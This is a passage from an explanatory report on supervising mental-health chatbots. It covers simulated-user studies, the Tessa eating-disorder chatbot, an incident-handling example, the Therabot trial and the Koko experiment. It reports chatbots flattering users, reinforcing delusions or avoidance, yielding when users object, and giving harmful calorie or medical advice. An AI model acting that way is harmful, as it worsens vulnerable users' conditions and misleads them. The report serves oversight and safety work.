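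Harm can also build up over several replies that each look kind. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an LLM play users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission to do something risky. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine models, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1. An LLM judge scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk.

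Most of the nine models behaved in concerning ways with some simulated users, especially those with psychosis or mania, and the risk tended to grow as the conversation went on. Newer models were safer, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, though it also played the simulated users, which may have helped its score. All nine models are now more than a year old, so their ranking matters less to a supervisor than the way risk grew during conversations.

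*SAFE-Teen* (2026) found a related weakness in 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When chatbots had no special instructions about teenagers, their failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points if the teenager objected to an answer. Tests in which the user accepts the first answer will not detect this weakness.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) audited ordinary treatment advice from 41 models, using 19 case descriptions that included PTSD and autism. The researchers wrote each case three ways, as if a clinician, a relative or the person affected were asking, and collected 35,055 replies. For PTSD, 92.4% of the relevant replies recommended EMDR, an established therapy in which the patient recalls the trauma while making guided eye movements.

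Flathers and colleagues didn't define correct answers, because experts often disagree about treatment, so their audit gives no rate of harmful advice. Of 541 replies that mentioned benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for generalised anxiety, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug wasn't a first choice. A user who skims the reply may miss these conditions and remember only the drug's name. An incident team investigating what advice a user received therefore needs to ask the user as well as read the transcript.

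### How often it happens in real use

These percentages don't measure how often real users are harmed. The University of Oxford, where some of the work on the 810 conversations took place, warns against reading them that way because the simulated users were designed to put the chatbots under stress.

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) looked for better evidence and found little. Their review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August and covers 119 articles. Of the 29 about using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 tested replies to invented cases or standard questions, and only two studied patients' own conversations. One survey suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Users may also ignore poor replies, and the reviewers found no research that established whether such replies make users'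 mental health worse. Because they set out to map harms, they left out studies of benefits. They also did not grade the quality of the studies they included.

NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes a search of nearly 54,000 patients' health records that found cases where chatbot use appeared to have made an illness worse, mainly by strengthening delusions. The search could find only what patients told clinicians and clinicians wrote down, so it can't show how common such harm is.

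The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations by Stamatis and colleagues comes closer, but it counted only missed responses to suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot that told every user with PTSD to stay at home would have passed. A service that wants to know how often it gives harmful advice has to decide what counts as harmful for the people it serves, then count its own cases.

### Harms particular to PTSD and autism

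*Responsible Trauma Research* (2026) explains that PTSD treatment tries to overcome avoidance of reminders, because controlled, repeated contact with them can weaken the reaction. A chatbot that helps someone avoid reminders may bring relief that evening but keep the fear going for months.

The evidence for this loop comes from related conditions. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe it in OCD, where reassurance brings brief relief, so the person asks for it again. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years, draws on earlier research to warn that a chatbot that is always available and agreeable can become a new place to seek reassurance. Neither work tested for the loop in people with PTSD. In the 810 conversations, users who wanted reassurance received the least concerning replies of the six groups. The models may handle such requests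 fairly well, or a broad score for concerning behaviour may barely change when a reply is gentle but wrong.

The opposite mistake is to push someone into trauma work alone. Contact with reminders of trauma helps when it is controlled, but a user who starts describing an assault to a chatbot while alone has nobody to control that contact. *Responsible Trauma Research* adds that PTSD can make it harder to tell a dangerous situation from a safe one, so telling a user to go out and face everything could also put them at risk. The tests above did not measure how often chatbots make this mistake.

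The best evidence of harmful advice to autistic users is Wohn and colleagues' finding that social advice shifted towards avoidance. Sycophancy is also a risk. If a user has mistaken a colleague's joke for an insult, the chatbot may agree and help write an angry reply, which no crisis filter would detect.

Some autistic people also rely on a chatbot because they have no one else to ask, as several participants at Carnegie Mellon did. It is uncertain whether this reliance harms them. Most of the research on dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed is correlational and doesn't single out autistic users. One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. Reliance still matters after an incident, because a person who consults the chatbot every day may have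 acted on the same bad advice many times and may have nobody else to check it with.

### Tessa

The best-known withdrawal of a mental-health chatbot came in 2023, when the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took down Tessa, which ran on software from the company Cass. Researchers had designed Tessa as a scripted programme to help prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk, those who used Tessa became slightly less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

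Cass later added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. NEDA said it had not known about the change, while Cass said their contract allowed it. In May 2023, shortly before NEDA was due to close its telephone helpline, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its responses. Tessa recommended that she eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, weigh herself every week and measure her body fat with callipers. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tried it and got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline at the end of May.

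A clinician retesting Tessa before the new feature went live would very probably have caught the fault within a few minutes by asking it how to lose weight. For that to happen, NEDA would have had to insist on approving every change, including those its supplier considered routine. The Irvine team's rule against giving numeric targets in conversations about disordered eating could have blocked the calorie figures even without a retest. Reviewers reading a random sample of conversations might also have found the advice, but only after users had received it. The trial offered no protection because it had tested a program that users were no longer getting.

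Withdrawing Tessa protected future users. It could not correct the advice for anyone who had read it before Maxwell did.

### Who does what

A service needs to assign the work before anything goes wrong. The table shows a workable division for a service with its own clinicians. The last column shows how much of the work depends on being able to reach the user.

| Step | Who does it | If nobody can identify or reach the user |
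|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reviewer, therapist, user or relative | Staff see the advice but not what the user did next |
| Stop | Engineer on duty, on a clinician's instruction | Still possible |
| Contact the user | The user's therapist, or a clinician at the service | Staff can only leave a message in the app |
| Correct the advice | The same clinician | The correction waits until the user returns, if they do |
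| Bring in a clinician | Therapist or service clinician | Nobody assesses the harm or offers care |
| Record | The person in charge of clinical safety | The outcome is "unknown", which is different from "no harm" |
| Find the cause | Engineer and clinician together | Possible if the service kept the conversation |
| Look for other affected users | Engineer searches, clinicians confirm | Staff can count conversations but not help the people in them |
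| Repair | Engineer, with a clinician's approval | Still possible |
| Retest | Clinicians who did not make the repair | Still possible |
| Disclose | The head of the service | Only a public notice can reach them |

A service with anonymous users can therefore fix its chatbot fairly well while doing almost nothing for the person the chatbot harmed. It can avoid this by asking users for contact details at sign-up and explaining when it would use them. Some people will refuse or leave, and the service should tell those who stay anonymous that it can't warn them about a mistake.

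### One case from start to finish

Suppose Elena has PTSD after an assault at a street market. On Monday evening she tells the chatbot that coaches her between therapy sessions that she panicked in a supermarket and left. The chatbot praises her for listening to her body and advises her to avoid all crowded places until she feels ready. She thanks it. The live check raises no alert because nothing in the conversation suggests suicide or self-harm.

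The following Monday, a reviewer reads the conversation as part of the random sample and alerts the clinician on duty. The clinician judges that Elena isn't in immediate danger but that someone should reach her that day, since she may have spent a week turning down invitations and ordering her food online. If the coach had recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, staff would have had to call her within minutes.

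The clinician asks the engineer on duty to stop the advice. The engineer first saves an exact copy of the conversation, then adds a temporary rule: when any client asks whether to go somewhere that frightens them, the coach shows a prewritten reply and suggests discussing the question with their therapist. The rest of the coach keeps running because switching it off completely, though simpler, could hurt people who depend on it. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of the companion chatbot Soulmate after it shut down, in which users compared the loss to the death of a loved one.

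The engineer also has to replace the bad reply in the material the coach reads, while keeping the original in the incident record. If the coach receives the earlier messages each time Elena writes, they will include its own bad advice, and it may build on it. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that when Weilnhammer and colleagues intervened early in a conversation, the benefit lasted through the next five exchanges. The University of Oxford describes the intervention as replacing a single concerning reply.

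Elena's therapist then phones her and gets no answer, which is the usual result. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied clinicians' attempts to contact users of Sona, a generative mental-health chatbot, who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts. In the first group, in April 2026, clinicians first called an average of about 11 minutes after the alert but reached only 25 of 81 people (31%). In a second group, in July, they also sent text messages and reached 73 of 172 (42.4%).

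Text messages probably helped, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts in July were made by text. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and some people in the second group triggered several alerts, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them. All of these users had joined a research study, so a commercial service whose users never expected a call might reach a smaller share of them.

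Many of the people whom clinicians couldn't reach kept using Sona. In the first group, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with it. Glasner and colleagues point out that continued use doesn't show that these people were safe. It does mean that clinicians can use the app to send a message to people they can't reach by phone. Elena's therapist therefore puts a correction at the top of the app, where Elena will see it before she can start another conversation. The therapist also texts her "Please call me about your coach. This is not an emergency", which reveals nothing about her health to anyone who sees her phone.

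A person should write the correction, because the coach might soften it or agree with Elena if she objects. It could read: "Last Monday the coach told you to avoid all crowded places. That advice was wrong, and we are sorry. Avoiding them can make the fear last longer. You don't need to force yourself into a crowd either. Your therapist will help you plan small steps." Elena can then see which advice to disregard, and she is less likely to overcorrect by forcing herself into a crowd. Plain wording like this would also suit an autistic user who prefers literal language.

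If Elena didn't answer for several days, the service would have to decide how much more to do to reach her. Sona's clinicians made up to three more calls over three days and requested a welfare check only when they feared for someone's safety. They requested one in the July group, for a person who reported suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan, and local police visited. Sending police to Elena over advice about crowds would be disproportionate. Her therapist should keep trying to reach her and discuss the advice at the next appointment.

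Elena calls back on Tuesday. She has stopped taking the bus and missed two days of work. The therapist moves her appointment forward, and they plan a short visit to a quiet shop, then a busier one. The therapist also asks whether any place is actually unsafe, and learns that the man who assaulted her still works at the market. Avoiding that market is sensible, which a blanket software-written correction would have missed. They agree that Elena will keep using the coach, but not to decide where to go.

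If a client has no therapist, a clinician at the service would have to do this and then arrange a referral. Many clients would need this, since 18 of the 73 people Sona's clinicians reached in July had no other mental-health support.

The person in charge of clinical safety records the conversation, the times, who did what, and Elena's missed work. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes classifying such incidents by the type of problem, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. In Elena's case, the problem would be avoidance, the presumed mechanism reassurance, the severity moderate, the vulnerability PTSD, and the system feature the coach's memory of past conversations. Using the same headings each time makes it easier to spot similar cases. Sona's system kept prompting clinicians until they had documented each outcome, and all 365 alerts in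 the study ended with a complete record.

The record should include the coach's instructions and the exact version of the model. Recording the version can be difficult when another company supplies the model. Flathers and colleagues could lock only five of their 41 models to a dated version, and developers could update some of the others without notice. Without this record, the team may investigate a different version from the one that gave the advice.

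An engineer and a clinician replay Elena's conversation to find the cause. An LLM can answer differently each time, so a few good replies don't rule out the bad advice. If it appears in 1 of 20 replays on average, the team would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They then change one thing at a time. The advice disappears when they remove an instruction to "help the client feel safe", and becomes rarer when they shorten the conversation history. The instruction was reasonable for most clients, but for someone with PTSD the model treated feeling safe as a reason to stay at home.

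The team now has to assume that other clients got the same advice. The engineer uses an LLM judge to check every stored conversation for replies in which the coach encouraged the client to stay away from an ordinary place, because a search for "avoid" and "crowd" would miss a reply such as "maybe skip the party this time". The judge flags 140 conversations. Clinicians read them all and confirm 23, involving 19 clients. They also read some of the unflagged conversations to check for missed cases. The team needs to contact all 19 clients and correct the advice, as with Elena. If the service deletes conversations after 30 days to protect privacy, the team can't identify clients who received the advice earlier.

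A clinician rewrites the instruction so that the coach acknowledges fear without recommending avoidance, and leaves any plan for facing feared places to the therapist. Clinicians who didn't write the new version then test it by running Elena's conversation 300 times. If the bad advice never appears, its true rate in that conversation is below 1%, by the rule of three. They also test the coach with simulated clients who argue back, continue for many exchanges and describe places that really are dangerous. As with Grow Therapy's repairs, they check for the opposite fault, which here is urging people into crowds. The engineer removes the temporary rule only after these tests. Elena's conversation, with identifying details removed, then joins the standard tests.

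Finally, the head of the service tells the affected clients and their therapists what happened and makes any report the law requires. Clients should already know that a person may contact them after a problem. Several of the Sona users Glasner and colleagues interviewed were surprised when a clinician called, including some who remembered seeing a notice about it. One suggested a sign-up page, separate from the terms of service, saying that someone might call.

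The service should also publish a short account without names, because therapists elsewhere may use an AI coach with the same fault. If its staff reached 14 of the 19 clients, the service should report that they corrected the advice for 14 people and don't know what happened to the other five.

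## Overseeing a research study

Researchers usually need an ethics board to approve their plan and participants to consent before they can study a chatbot, whereas a company can release one to millions of people before any outsider has examined its safety plan. Companies and journalists later cite study results as evidence that such chatbots work, so anyone judging that evidence needs to know who monitored the conversations and how they handled problems.

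### Required and customary steps

In the United States, the main rules are in the Common Rule, a federal regulation that covers research conducted or funded by most federal departments. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for studies of products it regulates. Many universities and hospitals apply the same standards to all their research. A company that pays for its own study of an unregulated chatbot may not need a board's approval under federal law, although a few states, including Maryland, extend the requirement to privately funded research.

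| Step | What US rules require | What is customary or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol (the written plan) | Enough detail for the board to judge the risks; public registration of many clinical trials | Publishing the full protocol before the results |
| Ethics board | Approval before the study starts, unless the study is exempt | Asking someone who understands LLMs to advise the board |
| Screening and exclusions | Fair selection, with no unnecessary risk | Excluding people in crisis or with psychosis or mania |
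| Consent | An explanation of the risks and of confidentiality, unless the board waives consent | Stating who reads conversations, and at what hours |
| Monitoring | A safety plan where appropriate, and in every clinical trial that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds | Reading every message in an early trial |
| Escalation | No set procedure | Named staff, response times and a crisis plan |
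| Adverse events | Prompt reports to the board of unexpected problems that put people at risk | A record of every harm, whatever its cause |
| Independent safety board | For NIH-funded trials at several sites that could put participants at risk | For other large or risky trials |
| Stopping rules | None in general | Limits set before the first person joins |
| Publication | Results on a public registry for many clinical trials | A journal article that reports harms as well as benefits |

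These rules leave many decisions about a chatbot study to the researchers and the board. For example, no federal rule requires anyone to read participants' conversations. Rush's ethics board approved the Socrates 2.0 study, in which nobody watched the conversations live. The team that tested Therabot read every message.

### The Therabot trial

The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz have been developing Therabot, a generative chatbot based on CBT, at Dartmouth College since 2019. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) report their trial of Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. It was the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

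The team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. It randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to chat every day for four weeks. Participants in that group could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

Participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many were in more than one of these groups. The trial's registry entry, which Veeva reproduces, shows that they qualified through questionnaires, although Dartmouth described them as "diagnosed" in its announcement. The trial did not recruit people for PTSD or autism, so it is only indirect evidence about either.

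*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's independent review of the paper, gives the main results. The depression figures in the table are average falls in score on a scale from 0 to 27. The other figures are effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), which compare the two groups' improvement. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

| Symptoms | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
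|---|---|---|
| Depression, Therabot group | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
| Depression, waiting list | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Anxiety, difference between groups | 0.84 (95% interval 0.38–1.30) | 0.79 (0.32–1.26) |
| Weight concerns, difference between groups | 0.82 (0.26–1.37) | 0.63 (0.07–1.18) |

Dartmouth's headline figure is a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms in the Therabot group. That includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. People on the waiting list also improved, so the 3.5-point gap between the groups at four weeks is a better estimate of what access to Therabot added. A fall of 5 points is usually considered meaningful for an individual patient. The Therabot group's average fall was larger than that, but the gap between the groups was smaller.

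The Therabot trial still provides much stronger evidence than the Socrates 2.0 study, because it had a randomised control group and only seven of its 210 participants dropped out. Its main weakness is how it compared the groups, since participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms. Dartmouth's claim that the results match those of human therapy relies on comparisons with other studies, because the trial didn't randomly assign anyone to a therapist. National Elf Service adds that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment and that the sample was well educated.

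### Planning, screening and consent

A protocol should explain why the chatbot is ready for people to use. Therabot's first versions were not ready. In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, Jacobson described training one model on conversations from online support forums. When he typed that he was depressed, it replied as though it were depressed too and wanted its life to be over. A second model, trained on videos used to teach therapists, tended to answer "mm-hmm" and soon blamed the user's parents. Clinicians approved of about one in ten of its replies.

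The team then wrote its own training conversations, and a second team member reviewed each one. Clinicians eventually approved of about 90% of the replies. The researchers spent two more years looking for dangerous behaviour, such as helping an underweight user lose weight, and added training material whenever they found any.

An ethics board can ask for this kind of history without understanding the technology, including how many replies failed, who judged them, and whether the developer has changed the model since. A pass rate of 90% means that one reply in ten fell short, so the board would have reason to require that staff read the replies as a condition of approving a trial.

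The team then has to decide whom to exclude. According to the registry entry, the Therabot trial excluded people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis and those in treatment for active suicidality. This probably made the trial safer, but the results don't cover these groups, whom a public release would reach.

The Socrates 2.0 study had no specific exclusions because Held and colleagues wanted a broad sample. They used a questionnaire on mania and psychosis to describe participants, without screening anyone out, and planned to direct people to support services if they said they needed more help. Excluding nobody would have been reasonable if staff had been watching, but they weren't. The lack of monitoring would also have been easier to defend if the highest-risk people had been excluded. Participants turned out to have mostly mild symptoms, but the team couldn't have known that in advance.

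Exclusions are a particular problem in PTSD trials because many people with PTSD have had suicidal thoughts. A trial that excludes all of them will be safer, but researchers will learn little from it about ordinary patients. It is usually better to exclude people in immediate danger, include those with a history of suicidal thoughts, and monitor them closely.

Researchers need to tell participants during consent who will read their conversations. Jacobson said the Therabot team made it very clear that staff were reading the transcripts. The Socrates 2.0 team told participants, during consent and again when introducing the tool, that staff were not reading their conversations. Both teams were honest about this, which matters because someone who wrongly believes that staff are watching may tell the chatbot about a crisis and wait for help.

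Many studies fall between these two arrangements because staff read messages only during working hours. The consent form and the app should then both state those hours. A sentence such as "If you write at night, nobody will read it until 9 a.m." is enough. Night-time cover is a concern because Dartmouth noticed that Therabot's use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night.

The form should also state whether conversations will be used to train later versions of the chatbot. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that his team had never used study conversations this way because doing so would need every participant's consent.

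When participants are children, US rules normally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. The Noora trial included children as young as 11. A parent may want a child to sound more typical when the child doesn't want to, so researchers should ask the child separately and treat a refusal as final.

### How staff watched the Therabot trial

Therabot's replies reached participants before staff read them. During the first half of the trial, Jacobson read every message to and from the chatbot, usually within about an hour, and other team members read messages too. Jacobson told What's Your Problem? that he didn't get much sleep.

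Although an hour is fast for correcting bad advice, it is slow for someone about to attempt suicide, so the trial also had an automatic crisis plan. In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn describes a separate model that checked for signs of danger. When it found any, a flashing button let the participant contact 911, the 988 crisis line or a text line, and a staff member called or texted them.

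Therabot kept responding even if the participant ignored the button and wouldn't answer the phone. Jacobson argued that cutting off a person in danger from something they were willing to use could make matters worse. This approach seems sensible when staff are following the conversation. Without staff, the chatbot could be the person's only support after failing to persuade them to get help.

Staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Both figures appear in the *NEJM AI* paper's abstract and in National Elf Service's coverage.

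Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. Multiplying this by 106 gives about 27,560 messages from participants, not counting Therabot's replies.

| Reason for contact | Contacts | Per participant | Per 1,000 participant messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | 15 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Inappropriate reply | 13 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Total | 28 | 0.26 | 1.02 |

That is roughly one contact for every four people given Therabot, or one for every 1,000 messages they sent. Staff may have contacted some people more than once, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of them needed help. About 5% of the group never used Therabot. If the average of 260 messages excludes them, the total rate is slightly higher, at about 1.07 contacts per 1,000 messages.

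The period covered is also uncertain. The abstract describes the usage figures as covering four weeks, but one participant used Therabot on 60 different days. The message count therefore probably includes some messages from later weeks, and the 28 contacts may also include some from that time.

Many of the corrections concerned a problem that the team hadn't thought to test for in two years of safety work and discovered by reading the conversations. Participants described medical symptoms, including those of sexually transmitted infections, and asked how to treat them. Therabot answered when it should have referred them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but staff contacted everyone involved and recommended seeing a physician.

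### A chatbot and its supervisors

The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team that read every message, corrected the chatbot's mistakes and phoned people who seemed to be in danger. The results don't show what would happen if a company released the same software without that team.

The staff probably contributed little to the average fall in symptoms. They contacted at most 28 of the 106 people, and a phone call about a medical question is unlikely to relieve depression. Heinz and colleagues also tried to keep the amount of staff contact similar in the two groups. Being watched could still have affected everyone. Some participants may have trusted Therabot more because clinicians were checking it, while others may have told it less.

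Without staff, the 13 inappropriate replies would have gone uncorrected. In the 15 safety cases, participants would still have had Therabot's own response and the crisis button, but nobody would have called. They might all have been fine, but we can't tell from the trial because staff rightly stepped in.

The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. If Therabot seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 users, there would be a 90% chance that a group of 106 included no such case. The exclusions make it even harder to predict the risk to the public.

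This level of supervision would be very expensive for a large number of users. If 100,000 people used Therabot as the trial's participants did, they would send 26 million messages, and staff would need to contact users about 26,000 times. Jacobson told the podcast that a public version would have less oversight than the trials, with software flagging the messages that people should see. That software might have missed the medical questions, which nobody had foreseen.

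Researchers could test the flagging software before relying on it alone. In the next trial, staff would continue to read everything while the software ran alongside, without influencing what they read. The team would then count the problems that staff caught but the software missed. If there were many, the trial results would not support releasing the chatbot with flags alone.

When the results of Dartmouth's Therabot study came out, Heinz, one of the researchers, said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. He also said that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly right away, if a participant is in danger or the chatbot responds badly.

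### Recording harm and deciding when to stop

The number of times staff stepped in doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Some participants may have followed bad advice before staff corrected it, and others may have got worse without telling the chatbot. Researchers should therefore ask every participant at set times about new suicidal thoughts, hospital visits, worsening symptoms and anything harmful they did because of the chatbot's advice.

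Researchers should ask the control group the same questions as the chatbot group. Staff who read the chatbot group's messages will learn about suicidal thoughts that would go unnoticed in people on a waiting list. The chatbot could then seem to cause a problem that was equally common in both groups. Researchers can avoid this by counting only events that both groups report in the same way.

The protocol should define harm for the particular group being studied. People in PTSD treatment sometimes feel worse for a while when they start to face traumatic memories, so researchers need to decide in advance how severe and prolonged a worsening must be to count as an adverse event. They should also record increased avoidance, which a participant may experience as relief. In an autism study, harms might include exhaustion from masking, or withdrawal from other people after repeated criticism from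 the chatbot.

The people who built a chatbot are poorly placed to decide whether it caused an injury. An independent safety board, often called a data and safety monitoring board, can review the harms in each group during the trial and recommend a pause. For a small study, one clinician from outside the team may be enough. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Jacobson and Heinz have co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring Therabot into use. Independence will therefore matter more for Therabot in future.

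The board's decisions are easier to defend if the team sets a stopping rule before the trial. A death or suicide attempt that might be linked to the chatbot should pause the trial immediately. For less extreme harms, the team can set a numerical limit. In a trial with 106 chatbot users, for example, the team might accept 1% of them receiving a seriously harmful reply but not 5%.

| Pause when this many users are affected | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 5% |
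|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 90% |
| 4 | 2% | 78% |

Pausing at the third case seems better here. A needless pause would delay the trial somewhat, but with the higher limit there is a 22% chance that the trial of a dangerous chatbot would finish without a pause. The rule works only if staff find the harmful replies, so it would be almost useless in a study where nobody reads the conversations until the end.

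The team also needs a plan for ending access, whether the trial stops early or finishes on time. Heinz told Valley News that some participants had formed a bond with Therabot and were probably disappointed when the trial ended. His team now ends each study with a formal hand-off. For someone with no therapist, a useful hand-off would include an appointment or referral as well as a list of phone numbers.

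### Three studies compared

The table compares the Therabot trial with the Socrates 2.0 study and the main Noora trial. "Not stated" means that the published accounts do not mention a measure, though the researchers may still have taken it.

| | Therabot | Socrates 2.0 | Noora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 adults, of whom 106 used the chatbot | 61 adults, all of whom had access | 30 autistic people aged 11–35, of whom 15 used the chatbot |
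| Exclusions | Bipolar disorder, active psychosis, current treatment for active suicidality | No specific exclusions | People who couldn't hold a conversation or already gave suitable replies more than 60% of the time |
| Who read what | Staff read all messages | Nobody read live; the protocol planned a later review by CBT therapists | Two raters checked 300 of 3,988 user replies |
| How soon | Usually within about an hour in the first half; later speed not stated | Timing of the review not stated | Timing not stated |
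| Crisis plan | Risk detection, crisis button, call or text from staff | Crisis numbers always on screen; participants told to seek help elsewhere | Not stated |
| Harms reported | 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections; the abstract gives no separate count of adverse events | Number of adverse events not stated | No toxic comments in the sample; effect on masking not measured |

Noora's exercises are narrow, which justifies monitoring it less closely than open-ended therapy. Lighter monitoring is harder to justify for Socrates 2.0, because users discussed their own distressing beliefs with it, including some about trauma.

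Comparing a study's protocol with its published results can show whether planned safety checks were reported. The Socrates 2.0 protocol planned for 100 users and a review of the transcripts for harmful or inappropriate replies. The results paper by Held and colleagues covers 61 users and gives no findings from that review, so readers can't tell whether it found serious problems. Authors should report how many conversations they checked and how many problems they found, even if they found none.

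### Koko

In October 2022, the peer-support service Koko tested AI-written messages on people seeking help, without approval from an ethics board. On Koko, users describe their problems and other users send them encouragement. During the test, a helper could ask OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft a reply, then edit, send or reject it. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages.

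Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that people had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages written by humans alone, but the approach stopped working when people learned a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and told them the truth only afterwards.

Morris said this was a misunderstanding, and that the "people" who had lost interest were himself and his team, who came to find the messages formulaic. He said Koko had explained the bot to users when they joined and labelled each AI-assisted message as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He later added that the feature was "opt-in", according to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*.

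If Morris's account is right, the charge of deception is much weaker than it first seemed. But informed consent to an experiment requires more than a note about who wrote a message. People also need to know what the company is testing, what could go wrong and how to get support without taking part. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender argued that researchers should not experiment in such a sensitive setting without informed consent and ethical review.

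Morris also told Vice that the test would have been "exempt" at a university, because Koko collected no identifying information and the test added no risk. This is doubtful. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless behavioural studies, but only if the participants are adults who agree in advance. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reports that most people who had used Koko's services were adolescents. Universities also don't usually let researchers decide that their own study is exempt.

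Koko was not a university, however, and Gizmodo concluded that the test didn't need a board's approval, so it was probably legal. Koko should still have asked for an outside review. A board would very likely have asked how recipients could decline AI-assisted messages and what would happen if a message upset them. Answering these questions first might have delayed the test by a few weeks.

The test also shows how human-in-the-loop oversight can fall short. A person approved every message, which the Therabot team didn't require, but the approvers were other users, some of whom had come to Koko for help themselves. John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in digital tools, told Gizmodo that peer support can work well when people are trained, and that Koko's users weren't. Morris reported that response times had halved, to well under a minute. Helpers may have spent less time typing, but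 the faster responses also suggest that many drafts got only a quick look.

Koko stopped the test after a few days. Morris had no plans to publish it as a study, so outsiders can't check the ratings or find out whether any message did harm.

### Studies under way

Stanford's CREATE centre is developing a tool for PTSD patients to use between therapy sessions. The centre will need a safety plan that covers risks the Therabot trial was not designed to measure, such as patients avoiding more places or facing a traumatic memory alone at night. The plan should also state how often each patient's therapist will check for these problems and how quickly they will respond.

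The planned TherapyTrainer trial needs different monitoring because someone has to check what the therapists learn and whether their patients get worse. Stanford's announcements describe both projects' aims but not their monitoring plans.

UC Irvine lists a trial of chatbots as a supplement to ordinary therapy, led by Sean Young. Veeva lists what appears to be the same trial, which plans to enrol 204 people who are in therapy and have had depression or generalised anxiety. It excludes anyone who has ever been diagnosed with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, or hospitalised for suicidality. These criteria are much stricter than those of the Therabot trial, which excluded people only if they were currently in treatment for active suicidality. They will probably make the trial safer, but less informative about people with a history of suicidal crises.

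As of July 2026, Dartmouth had several Therabot trials finishing or about to start in different clinical settings. Its public account of the trials doesn't describe the monitoring plans. In August, Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and Heinz couldn't say when or whether it would reach the market. Valley News reports that unrelated products use the name Therabot, so a clinician whose patient mentions it should check which one the patient means.

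Of the recent studies, the Sona study describes its follow-up calls and welfare checks in the most detail. Other teams could publish the same kind of information about their own studies without revealing anything private.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

Hua, Siddals and colleagues examined 160 studies of mental-health chatbots of all kinds from 2020 to 2024 in their systematic review, *Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots from rule-based systems to large language models* (*World Psychiatry*, 2025). Of the studies of LLM chatbots, 16% tested clinical efficacy, meaning whether symptoms improved, and 77% were still at an early stage of technical testing. The 16% is a share of studies, but articles about mental-health chatbots often report it as the share of LLM chatbot interventions that have had rigorous efficacy testing.

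The popular version changes the meaning in two ways. The reviewers counted studies, and several studies may examine the same chatbot while many products have none, so the figure doesn't show what share of chatbots have been tested. A study can also measure symptoms without being rigorous. The percentage is also out of date, because the review ended before the Therabot trial came out in March 2025. It would be accurate to say that 16% of the LLM chatbot studies in a review covering 2020 to 2024 tested clinical efficacy.

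## Meeting legal duties and checking a product's claims

A company that releases a chatbot outside a research study usually doesn't need approval from an ethics board, so its duties come from consumer, licensing and medical-device law. In the United States, most laws written for these chatbots are state laws. They differ widely, but hardly any require a person to read what a chatbot writes.

### What five states require

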